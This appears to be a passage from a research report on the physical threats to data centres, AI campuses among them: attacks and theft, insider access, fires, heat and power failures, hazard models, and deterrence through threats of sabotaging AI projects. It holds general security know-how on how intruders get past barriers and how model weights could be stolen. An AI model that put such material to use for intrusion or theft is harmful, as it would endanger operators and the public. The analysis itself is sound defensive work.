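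Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The same man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and an anti-AI manifesto, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). The arrest in that article was of a 22-year-old Californian accused of threatening a data centre developer on Facebook. By September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to local officials and arrests at public meetings as a national pattern.

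These attacks show that a few opponents of AI are willing to use violence. They are weak evidence of the danger to a guarded data hall, because the front door of a house is a much easier target. Most opposition is peaceful, and an arrest at a rowdy council meeting does not suggest that the person would attack a building.

### Theft

Public records contain few data centre burglaries. In late 2017 and early 2018, thieves took about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centres in Iceland, and the suspects police arrested included a security guard. In October 2007, masked robbers used a power saw to cut through a wall of a Chicago data centre run by the hosting company CI Host, attacked the night manager with a stun gun and left with at least 20 servers. The Register reported that it was the site's fourth burglary in about two years.

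AI hardware has raised the value of a successful raid. *The New Front Line* (Kleyman, 2026) puts the price of an Nvidia DGX B200, a single machine with eight AI chips, at roughly half a million dollars, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for an ordinary server. But the machine weighs over 100 kilograms, so a thief would need a lifting device and a van, as well as a buyer willing to take stolen goods. A storage drive is much easier to carry. A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to anyone without the key, so a thief after the weights would do better to copy them from a running system.

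### How an intruder reaches a rack

The fence is the first barrier to a stranger on foot, and its cameras and vibration sensors should raise the alarm. Inside the lobby, a guard checks each visitor's identity against a list of approved visits. The visitor then passes through a mantrap, a small chamber with two doors that never open at the same time, which stops a second person from slipping in behind a badge holder. The data hall has its own reader, often with a fingerprint or iris scan, and admits only people with work to do there. In a colocation hall, the tenant's racks may stand inside a locked cage. The rack itself has a lock, and better ones record every opening.

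Each barrier delays a forced entry. Suppose a burglar needs one minute to get through the fence, three for the outer door, four for the hall door and two for the cage. If a sensor detects the burglar at the fence before the cutting starts, guards have ten minutes to respond. If the first alarm is on the hall door, they have only six. With the same barriers, guards who take eight minutes to arrive would stop the theft in the first case but not in the second.

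Intruders can also avoid the doors, as the robbers in Chicago did. NPSA recommends grilles on any duct or drain large enough for a person, and mesh on smaller ducts that someone could use to pass items out of a secure area. It also advises locking and monitoring the covers of cable chambers. The meet-me room needs particular care because it connects directly to customers' racks, and some of the data crossing it may be unencrypted.

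### Why a valid pass defeats most of these controls

If four independent layers of security each stop 70 percent of strangers, fewer than one stranger in a hundred gets through all four. The calculation fails for a technician with a valid badge, because the guard, the mantrap and the hall reader all check whether the person is authorised, and the technician is. Nobody finds it odd when a technician opens a rack, carries tools or removes a failed drive. In a shared building, the people nearby may work for other companies and not know which racks the technician should be touching.

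Insiders can exploit their knowledge as well as their passes. Lee notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines insider risk broadly enough to include people who misuse their knowledge of an organisation. For example, a former guard with no badge may still remember where the cameras point and when the shift changes.

Prosecutors charged Chamel Abdulkarim with arson over a warehouse fire in Ontario, California, in April 2026. Abdulkarim worked for the contractor that ran the building for the paper-goods maker Kimberly-Clark, so a fence would not have kept the suspect out. The building was a total loss, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Chamel Abdulkarim arraignment*. The same act would probably destroy less in a data hall, which contains far less fuel than a warehouse full of tissues and usually has fire suppression.

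The remaining defences limit what a pass holder can do. An operator can issue a badge that works only for one hall during one repair, send an escort, require two people to open a sensitive rack and count drives on the way out. Kleyman also recommends comparing door records with computer logins. If an engineer logs in at a terminal inside the hall without having badged in, either the badge system or the login is wrong, and the operator should find out which. But an escort who doesn't understand the work may mistake the installation of a malicious device for a repair, and logs often reveal a theft only after it has happened. Door controls also don't apply to a support engineer who logs in from abroad. Frontier AI developers may add stricter vetting of their staff.

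### What the AFCOM survey measured

In the 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, 61 percent of respondents ranked human threats, "internal or external", among their top concerns. Ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, came second at 58 percent. Human threats led the list for the first time in ten years, according to an article by Kleyman that AFCOM published. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact question.

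The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so respondents must have been able to name more than one concern. Bloomberg Government nevertheless reported that more than half had called human threats the biggest risk, which the published figures do not support. The three-point lead is also small. If respondents chose the two threats independently, the margin of error on the gap would be about four points either way with 1,000 respondents and about eight with 300. The categories also overlap, since a ransomware attack may begin with a bribed employee.

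Even a perfect survey of managers' concerns would not give a rate of incidents, which requires a count of incidents and a count of the sites exposed to them. Lee puts the number of data centres worldwide at over 10,000. If intruders broke into 20 of those in a year, the rate would be about 0.2 percent. Most managers could still reasonably rank intruders among their top concerns, because a single intrusion could do so much damage. Concern can also rise after one well-publicised attack even if attacks have not become more frequent.

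In the survey, 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years. The most common changes were better surveillance, stricter vetting of contractors and stronger perimeters. Because such changes cost money, they are better evidence of serious concern than a ranking. But customers or insurers may have demanded them, and they don't measure how often break-ins occur.

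### Missing cases and interested parties

Operators have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. Some of CI Host's customers said the company took days to admit to the 2007 robbery. According to Bloomberg Government, more than 50 state breach laws and federal rules may require US companies to disclose some incidents. These rules mainly cover the loss of personal data or events that matter to investors, so a company that catches a contractor in the wrong server cage can usually deal with it privately. CISA had planned to study how data centre failures spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the work stopped during the partial government shutdown of early 2026.

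Official records can also mislabel a case at first. On the day of the Mesa explosion, police said a person had been electrocuted while tampering with equipment, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*. Prosecutors announced the explosives case five months later, so a count of bombings based on the first police statement would have missed it.

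Security companies have an interest in making the danger sound large. A few weeks after the first Gulf strikes, an executive at Salute, which sells guards and security equipment to data centres, told Bloomberg Government that he had seen "an incredible uptick" in enquiries, which is a measure of demand for his services. Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) claims that threats to American sites are rising rapidly and that US law leaves the sites few ways to stop a drone. Flashpoint sells threat monitoring, and its report gives no count of incidents and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The report also says that people online discussed using drones to deliver payloads like the acid balloons thrown in Amsterdam, but quotes none of them.

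Government warnings come from a less commercial source, but outsiders can rarely check them. The index of WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share threat information, lists a members-only intelligence report on increasing threats to data centres, technology executives and officials who support construction. According to Tom's Hardware, leaked reports from other US intelligence centres put several kinds of grievance, and even social media trolling, into one category. One leaked warning is more specific. SOFX, a defence news site, reports that an intelligence centre in Northern Virginia believed anti-government extremists had already done "pre-operational planning" against data centres. Planning is more serious than angry posts, but without names or dates outsiders cannot tell whether the warning refers to new plots or to old ones like Pendley's.

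## Fire, heat, flood and power loss: past failures and hazard models

Data centre accidents are better documented in public than break-ins. State investigators report on large fires, and cloud providers often publish minute-by-minute accounts of outages because customers demand an explanation. The better records show how a small fault spread and which protections failed.

### The Strasbourg fire of 2021

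The French cloud company OVHcloud had four working data centres on one site in Strasbourg and was building a fifth. Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, a fire broke out on the ground floor of the second building, SBG2. The most detailed account is *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French state's investigator of industrial accidents.

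An electrical fault occurred almost simultaneously in a UPS and in its lead batteries, which stood in a separate room. The alarm went off at 00:35, a guard found thick smoke two minutes later, and firefighters arrived at 00:59. They could use very little water because the building was still live. The site had no easily reached main switch, and staff had to disable the backup generators before the grid supply was cut, or they would have started automatically. The grid company cut the supply from a substation upstream at 01:50, but charged batteries kept feeding the building after that. BEA-RI estimates that the site was electrically safe only at about 02:30, nearly two hours after the alarm. By then SBG2 was burning from top to bottom.

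The building's design helped the fire spread. SBG2 cooled its servers with outside air that entered through openings in the façade, and smoke set off detectors on every floor within 15 minutes. The floors were wood, with a treatment meant to resist fire for an hour. None of the five buildings had an automatic extinguishing system. The one hydrant nearby delivered less than 1,000 litres a minute, so the firefighters called in a fireboat, which arrived just before three. A two-hour fire wall largely protected the neighbouring SBG3, even though some of its fire doors had been left open. OVH told the investigators that the industry's fire safety guide appeared ten years after the company designed SBG2. That is a fair point about the guide, but sprinklers were already a long-established technology at the time of the design.

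BEA-RI did not establish what caused the fault. Technicians had recently worked on the UPS because it kept switching to bypass mode for no known reason. A sensor behind it recorded an odd humidity reading at about 23:15 and a sharper rise just after 00:30, which could mean a leak or a bad measurement. OVHcloud had no record of the unit's voltages and currents at the time. Computer Weekly later described a faulty UPS as the understood cause, which goes further than the investigators did.

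At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline. OVHcloud counted 65,000 affected customers and 120,000 affected services, according to BTW Media. The company put the cost at more than €105 million, including money set aside for claims, according to Data Center Dynamics. It had recovered €58 million from insurers by September 2021 (Business Insurance's *Fire at data center expected to cost $122 million* (2021)). The fire had destroyed only four of the twelve rooms in SBG1, but OVHcloud wrote off that building too after it began to smoke during the restart, as TechRadar's *OVH has had to can a second data centre following fire* reported. Some services took weeks to return, whereas downtime averaged 17.5 hours in the other data centre fires that Data Center Dynamics used for comparison.

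Some customers never got their data back. Data Center Dynamics reports that Bati Courtage, a French firm, had paid extra for automatic backups and learned nearly a month after the fire that OVHcloud had kept them in the building that burned down. A court ordered OVHcloud to compensate the firm and one other customer, though with a small fraction of the €6.5 million Bati Courtage had claimed.

### The London heat failures of 2022

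On 19 July 2022 the temperature in eastern England reached 40.3 °C, the highest ever recorded in the country. Google, Oracle and the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' all had data centre outages that day.

During the 2022 UK heatwave, several redundant cooling systems failed together in one Google building. The disruption lasted nearly 39 hours, based on the start and end times in Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). Google and Oracle caused part of their outages themselves by switching off working machines to protect them from the heat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022). Oracle's notice, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google And Oracle Data Cloud Shut Down As U.K. Battles Heatwave*, said the aim was to prevent "uncontrolled hardware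 failures".

Spare coolers give poor protection against a heatwave because hot outside air reduces the capacity of every cooler at once. A dry cooler sheds heat roughly in proportion to the temperature gap between its coolant and the outside air. Suppose a site with coolant at 50 °C needs three coolers on a 35 °C day and has a fourth as a spare. At 40 °C the gap shrinks from 15 degrees to 10, and all four coolers together shed only as much heat as about 2.7 did at 35 °C. The site is then short of cooling even though nothing has broken. Coolers are also more likely to trip or fail in these conditions, which reduces capacity further.

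### The Daejeon fire of 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers for the whole government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon data centre were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement when one battery caught fire. They were moving the batteries because NIRS had decided to keep batteries and servers apart after a battery fire at a private data centre in Pangyo in 2022.

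*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives the official timeline. The fire started at about 20:15. NIRS cut the power to the burning room at 23:02 and shut down everything else in the building between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning. Firefighters finished at 18:00 that day. Although only one server room had burned out, all 709 government systems on the site stopped, including the one doctors and laboratories use to report infectious diseases.

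Restarting the undamaged rooms took much longer than putting out the fire. Workers first repaired the cooling on the lower floors, then cleaned dust out of a neighbouring server room, which got its power back only on 11 October. By mid-November 693 systems were running again in Daejeon. The other 16 had moved to a data centre in Daegu, and the last of them returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

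The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI), published its findings in September 2026. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) describes a chain of subcontracts ending with two firms not registered for electrical work. Their workers dismantled the battery racks without the manufacturer's help, left cable ends poorly insulated and did not cut all the power. 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (2026) reports that only one of eight breakers was off. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) places the failing battery in the basement, but the official record clearly shows that the fire began upstairs.

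NIRS knew that outside workers were coming but never checked who they were, so a saboteur could have entered the same way. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that NIRS had also turned away fire inspectors, saying its server rooms were a security zone. Secrecy can protect a site from spies, but it can also keep inspectors from finding fire risks.

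The gas extinguishing system went off but had little effect, because a burning lithium battery produces its own oxygen (The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*). Staff asked firefighters to limit their use of water to protect the computers. The batteries were past their recommended ten years but had passed an inspection in June (The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*). An emergency check by officials also failed to prevent a fire at Lotte Innovate's private data centre in the same city. The fire broke out a day after the check, apparently in a UPS (The Korea Daily's *Fire breaks out at Lotte Innovate Data Center in Daejeon*).

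Only 54 of the 709 systems, or 7.6 percent, had a disaster recovery system. Of the 690 systems that had backups, 237 kept them in the same room as the originals, 김 reports. The government's shared file store, G-Drive, lost its data for that reason, according to ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나*. NIRS also had no target recovery times, so it started recovery with the worst-hit rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 were down for more than three weeks.

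The estimated loss depends heavily on what the estimate includes. NIRS put it at 59.7 billion won ($44 million) based on the market value of what it had lost, and at 107 billion won based on replacement cost. Academics working for the auditor added the cost to society and estimated 351.1 billion won. Many published outage figures count only the operator's own costs, so they probably understate the harm by a similar margin.

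The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. In October 2026 it announced that its 76 most important systems would each run in two data centres at once, so that it could restore them within an hour of a disaster (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*). On 3 December a committee of the science ministry approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing or moving major equipment in data centres (Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*).

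### A three-millisecond fault in the Netherlands

The most instructive failure of 2026 happened in July at a Dutch data centre where Google is a tenant. Nothing burned down, and the failure affected only a few dozen customers of some products. Google Cloud (2026) published a full timeline.

The outage began when grid voltage dropped for 3 milliseconds and breakers tripped on both of the site's supply lines, feeds A and B. Each feed had a backup machine, a diesel engine coupled to a rotating energy store. The machine on feed B took over, but the one on feed A had faulty components and did not, so three rows of racks had to switch from A to B. Two rows switched successfully, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost power completely, apparently because its equipment did not match the plan.

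The cooling failed for a separate reason. The chillers still had electricity, but their controller went offline during the dip and never sent the water pumps a restart command. With no water flowing, the chillers shut down. A second cooling system would normally have taken over, but building work had put it out of use.

One service's monitoring detected high temperatures within eight minutes, but Google says its main heat alert came 80 minutes after the dip. After a little over two hours, the air in the hall had risen to 44 °C. Google then switched off every machine it could still reach. The building's staff restored the water flow by changing the pumps from automatic to manual control, and the hall was back to normal temperature four hours and 41 minutes after the dip. Customers' services took longer to recover, and Google puts the whole disruption at 14 hours and 55 minutes.

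This hall nominally had two of every critical component, but it lost its spares to a broken part, a record that did not match the racks, and a construction project. None of these problems alone would have stopped the hall. The operator has since put the chiller controllers on a small portable UPS, an inexpensive fix for a fault that had disabled a whole cooling plant. Grid operators in Texas and the Netherlands now require large sites to stay connected through brief dips, according to a comparison by Song and colleagues, while PJM, whose grid includes Northern Virginia, does not. These rules keep the grid stable but do not ensure that a site's pumps restart.

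### How common each cause is

Individual cases cannot show which causes are common. Uptime Institute, an American company that certifies data centres, publishes the best-known analysis of outages each year. It combines a survey of several hundred owners and operators with a count of outages reported in the news. In the 2025 edition, 53 percent of the operators surveyed had had an outage in the previous three years. Power problems caused a little over half of the most recent serious outages. Only about one in ten operators rated their latest outage as serious or severe.

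If the risk is independent and the same each year, 53 percent over three years is about 22 percent a year (0.78³ ≈ 0.47, the share that had none). This rate is per respondent, and some respondents run dozens of buildings, so the rate for a single site must be lower. Operators also grade their own outages, and those with embarrassing records may not answer. The "power" category covers both grid failures and a UPS that broke on an ordinary day. The survey is good evidence that electrical faults deserve the most attention, but it is little help in estimating the risk of a disaster as rare as the one in Strasbourg, which could be missing from a sample of this size for many years.

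### Why dense halls leave so little time

The Dutch hall took about two hours to overheat. An AI hall with liquid cooling would have far less time, and a short calculation shows why. When heat goes into a coolant and nothing removes it,

degrees per second = heat in watts ÷ (mass in kilograms × specific heat).

About five of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks give off one megawatt of heat. The specific heat of water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, so one megawatt warms 1,000 kilograms of water by 1,000,000 ÷ 4,186,000, or about 0.24 degrees a second. At that rate, the water is 20 degrees hotter after 84 seconds.

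This applies when the pumps still run but the chillers have stopped. If the pumps stop too, the chips can overheat in less than a minute. Generators usually start within seconds, but a large chiller can need several minutes to return to full output after even a brief interruption. In a dense hall, restarting the cooling can therefore take longer than the water can keep absorbing the heat.

A tank of cold water can keep a data centre cool for a short time if its chillers stop. About 14,300 kilograms of water (600,000,000 J ÷ 41,860 J/kg) can absorb one megawatt of heat for ten minutes while warming by 10°C. A 100-megawatt hall would need about 1,400 tonnes, more than half an Olympic swimming pool. The tank helps only if the pumps and their controllers also have backup power.

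People are too slow to deal with the remaining risk. In the Netherlands, Google needed 55 minutes to shut down one service's machines in an orderly way, but a dense hall has to switch off automatically within a minute or two. Such a shutdown loses the work since a training run's last checkpoint, which costs much less than losing a hall full of accelerators. False alarms become expensive, though, because one bad sensor could halt the whole run.

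### How a hazard model works

A hazard model estimates what floods, storms, heat or earthquakes could do to a site that has never had one.

The analyst starts with the location, which is easy to get wrong. A postal address may be that of a company's front office, while the generators stand half a kilometre away on lower ground. The height of the lowest vital equipment matters as much as its position on the map.

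Flood hazard maps, such as those the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes in the United States, vary in detail. Some show only whether a place is inside a flood zone, while better ones give the depth of the water. Many leave out local flood walls and drains, or show them as they were years ago.

A flood map has to come with a probability. A 1-in-100-year flood is one with a 1 percent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. Over 20 years, a site has about an 18 percent chance of at least one such flood (1 − 0.99^20). The name misleads people into thinking that a place that flooded last year is safe for another 99 years. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because many rivers have less than a century of measurements and analysts have to extrapolate beyond the data.

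The fourth step estimates the financial loss using a damage curve, which links a measure of the hazard, such as water depth, to the share of the building's value destroyed. Suppose that floods between the 1-in-100-year and the 1-in-500-year level would cost a site $100 million, and anything worse $400 million. The yearly probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 percent, so each group adds $0.8 million and the expected loss is $1.6 million a year. Damage curves mostly come from ordinary buildings, but in a data centre, a few centimetres of water in a room with critical equipment may do more harm than a metre in the car park. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in 2012, it knocked out fuel pumps in the basement of one tower, and staff and customers of a data centre 17 floors up carried diesel up the stairs in buckets to keep its generator running.

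Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation for a future climate. Climate models convert a scenario of global greenhouse gas emissions into temperature and rainfall, and the analyst adjusts the probabilities to match. If the 1-in-100-year flood becomes a 1-in-50-year flood, its chance of occurring within 20 years rises from 18 to 33 percent. Global models predict average temperature better than intense rainfall in a particular place, so the results for heat are more reliable than those for local flooding.

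### What the models find

*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped 2,660 American data centres against natural hazards and power cuts. The hazard scores come from FEMA's National Risk Index, which rates every census tract, a small statistical area. Records of power cuts from 2014 to 2022, taken from a national database, were available only by county, so every tract in a county has similar outage figures.

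The researchers then looked for clusters using the local Moran's I, which multiplies a tract's score by the average score of its neighbours, with both measured from the national mean. If a tract is 2 standard deviations above the mean and its neighbours average 1.5 above, the product is +3. If such a result is too large to be chance, the tract belongs to a hot spot. Two negative scores also give a positive product, and these tracts form a cold spot. A negative product marks a tract that differs from its surroundings. For the joint results, the researchers used a version that pairs a tract's hazard score with its neighbours' number of power cuts, but only for the three hazards with the most data centres in hot spots.

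The study prints some shares as decimals with a percent sign, such as "0.099%" for 10 percent, so the table gives percentages recalculated from the counts.

| Hazard | Data centres in hot spots | In joint hot spots with power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 (34.3%) | 265 (10.0%) |
| Tornado | 793 (29.8%) | 263 (9.9%) |
| Earthquake | 765 (28.8%) | Printed as 765, probably an error |
| Wildfire | 275 (10.3%) | Not calculated |
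| River flooding | 259 (9.7%) | Not calculated |
| Coastal flooding | 251 (9.4%) | Not calculated |

The joint earthquake result is unusable because all five of its counts are identical to those for earthquakes alone. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong column. The tornado column adds up to 2,509 instead of 2,660. Its count of data centres outside any cluster, 1,272, is the same as in the earthquake column and may be another copying error. If so, the correct count is 1,423 and the 9.9 percent figure is still correct.

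Hurricane risk and frequent power cuts overlap only partly. There are 371 data centres (13.9 percent) in tracts with high hurricane risk whose neighbours have few power cuts, and 197 (7.4 percent) in tracts with low hurricane risk whose neighbours have many. A map of hurricane risk alone would therefore miss many of the places with frequent outages.

FEMA's index measures the expected yearly loss across a whole tract, adjusted for how vulnerable the residents are and how well the community can recover. A tract full of expensive buildings scores higher than empty land with the same weather, and data centres tend to stand near expensive buildings. The 34 percent is therefore not the share of data centres likely to suffer hurricane damage. The outage figures have a similar weakness, since they mostly reflect power cuts to homes and shops on local lines. Most of those cuts would not affect a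 large data centre with its own substation on the high-voltage network.

Esparza and colleagues also ranked counties for new construction. The three best were Koochiching in Minnesota and Schoolcraft and Houghton in Michigan. None of the three had a data centre, so low hazard alone is not enough to attract one.

Janosov's model in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) gives each area one score for its environment, including flood zones and summer temperatures, and another for its power grid, then keeps the lower of the two. A cool, dry county without transmission lines therefore scores badly. Janosov benchmarks the model against the 40 areas that already have very large data centres, so it favours places that resemble earlier choices, whether or not those choices were wise. The areas are also far too big for judging individual sites. About 4,350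 hexagons cover the contiguous United States, so each covers roughly 1,800 square kilometres, not the 25 the paper states, and can easily include both a flood plain and a safe hilltop.

The most widely quoted global figures come from XDI, an Australian company that sells climate risk analysis to banks, investors and governments. Its 2025 report covered nearly 9,000 working and planned data centres. In several of the most exposed hubs, including New Jersey, Hamburg, Tokyo and Hong Kong, XDI projected that 20 to 64 percent of data centres would be at high risk of physical damage by 2050. It also warned that insurance costs could triple or quadruple without lower emissions and better protection. XDI runs all the steps from location to climate scenario for each building, which makes its work closer to a true damage estimate than the American study. But XDI has a commercial interest in alarming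 results, and outsiders cannot check its damage curves. It also has to assume typical construction for most buildings, because owners rarely publish floor heights or cooling designs. Its results are more useful for ranking regions than for predicting the loss at a single site.

### Weather outside, faults inside

Of the four failures described above, only London's began with the weather. The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon started in backup power equipment, and the Dutch hall overheated because a controller could not keep working through a tiny electrical disturbance. These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they are not a representative sample, but Uptime Institute's survey shows a similar pattern.

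A hazard map would not have rated any of these three sites as dangerous for the reason it failed, because it doesn't cover wooden floors, old batteries in a server room or backups stored close to the original data. A badly built data centre in Koochiching County could score better than a well-built one in New Jersey and still be more likely to burn. The map also leaves out the risk of someone setting fire to the power cables.

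Incident records, by contrast, underrepresent rare, severe events. No gigawatt-scale AI campus has yet been through a great flood or a major earthquake, and the newest sites have operated for only a few summers, so they have had little exposure to extreme heat. Temperature averages also leave out such extremes. Janosov's model uses 30-year normals, which are adequate for comparing regions, but the cooling in London failed on a single afternoon hotter than any previously recorded in the country. A designer could not have anticipated that from the average July temperature.

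## Analyses of deterrence, dispersal and hardening

An attacker, unlike a flood, can respond to strong defences at one site by choosing another. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, sets out three ways to influence an attacker's decisions in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state can protect its sites so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or give rivals a reason to prefer peace. It has to pay for most protection in advance, and the spending may achieve little if one weak point remains. Threats can cost less, but rivals have to believe them, and they do little to deter a rival who expects to stay anonymous.

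### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Its concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody, so rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

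Sabotage would escalate in steps, from spying to covertly spoiling training runs, then to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Under this proposal, governments would discuss these steps in advance and build the largest sites far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if a lead in AI is dangerous enough to justify an attack, and if rivals can see the danger coming, are able to stop it and are willing to risk a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a standoff may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage.

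Some critics doubt that AI could give one state a sudden, decisive advantage. James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. He argues that the rival can hide, move and multiply its weapons, and that nobody can rehearse the attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one side wins. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do AI research without human help.

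Deciding when to attack is another problem. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a state can pass any threshold by small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that outsiders would struggle to follow a rival's progress. Satellites can measure a site's cooling plant but cannot detect what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the threshold, and say most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They add that deterrence can work even when thresholds are vague. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it would have to be.

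Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also question whether the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This objection applies to a campaign against a whole industry, but a strike meant to delay one training run might need to hit only a few of the largest campuses. The owner could then rebuild or move the work, as Wildeford and Delaney note, and the attacker would have risked nuclear war only for a delay. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American dominance.

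The RAND researchers' strongest argument is that sabotage leaves a government little worse off than giving up voluntarily, since it loses the project either way. Suppose a government values success at 100, loses 10 if rivals sabotage the project, and gets nothing if it never starts. With an 80 percent chance of sabotage, the expected value of going ahead is still 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The threat would deter this government only if the chance of sabotage exceeded about 91 percent or the attackers threatened something beyond the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a threat that failed to deter the government would slow the project, because the government would have to spend resources on protection.

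They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence. MAIM relies on striking first, so it does not need a surviving arsenal or proof of who carried out an attack. That answers several objections but creates a new difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 910 to justify a strike with a 10 percent chance of success, but only about 12 if the chance is 90 percent. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low, so both sides can wait. A state that must sabotage a rival before a deadline has no such reason to wait, and Mazarr and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance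 of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but anonymous sabotage will not do so if the rival blames a faulty cooling pump.

MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. RAND researchers recommend almost the opposite. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose deterring attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. The RAND advice is much easier to follow for operators that have customers to serve.

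American policy does not yet clearly commit to any of these approaches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap and recommends public commitments to respond to attacks, with the details largely classified. The gap is wider abroad, where, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites.

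### A model of strategic competition

Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, consider a broader contest in which each country tries to expand its own AI capacity and may degrade its rival's. Their model is a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show which variables raise or lower others. For example, adding accelerators increases demand for electricity and water. If these run short, the country invests in supply, but growth stalls until the new capacity arrives. An adversary can do damage at any of these points. Based on the model, inputs that are slow to replace seem to be the ones to look for, because a country waiting for transformers, for instance, can't benefit from having plenty of chips.

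The model also covers attacks without explosives. Clancy and Naugle suggest, for example, that an adversary might amplify local opposition to data centres, power lines or water projects. The diagram contains no measured quantities, so it cannot show whether destroying a substation would set a country back further than destroying a hall of chips. Clancy and Naugle leave numerical simulation to future work.

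### What the 2026 strikes test

The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia showed that states will attack commercial data centres in wartime. Neither American military power nor Russia's nuclear arsenal prevented them. But the strikes are a weak test of MAIM, because the countries involved were already fighting and none of the attackers was trying to stop a superintelligence project. Iran had also just lost its leader, so the threat of further punishment was less likely to deter it. A real test would be a state attacking a rival's leading AI project to stop it from developing superintelligence, or giving up its own project for fear of such an attack.

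Restraint is also hard to interpret. Clancy and Naugle noted in June that Iran had not carried out its threat to destroy Stargate UAE. Iran may have feared retaliation, but it may also have been short of missiles or seen little point in bombing a campus still under construction.

### The redesign of the UAE campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian strikes. They had intended to build a single 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with American companies. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, would stay where it was, with some added protection against air attack.

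The report relies on six people familiar with the matter. Four described the network. Three said the redesign included air defences, with drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Two said officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Only one mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42, which leads the project, neither confirmed nor denied the redesign to Reuters. It said that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. Both accounts could be accurate, because the first phase can continue while officials redesign the rest. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

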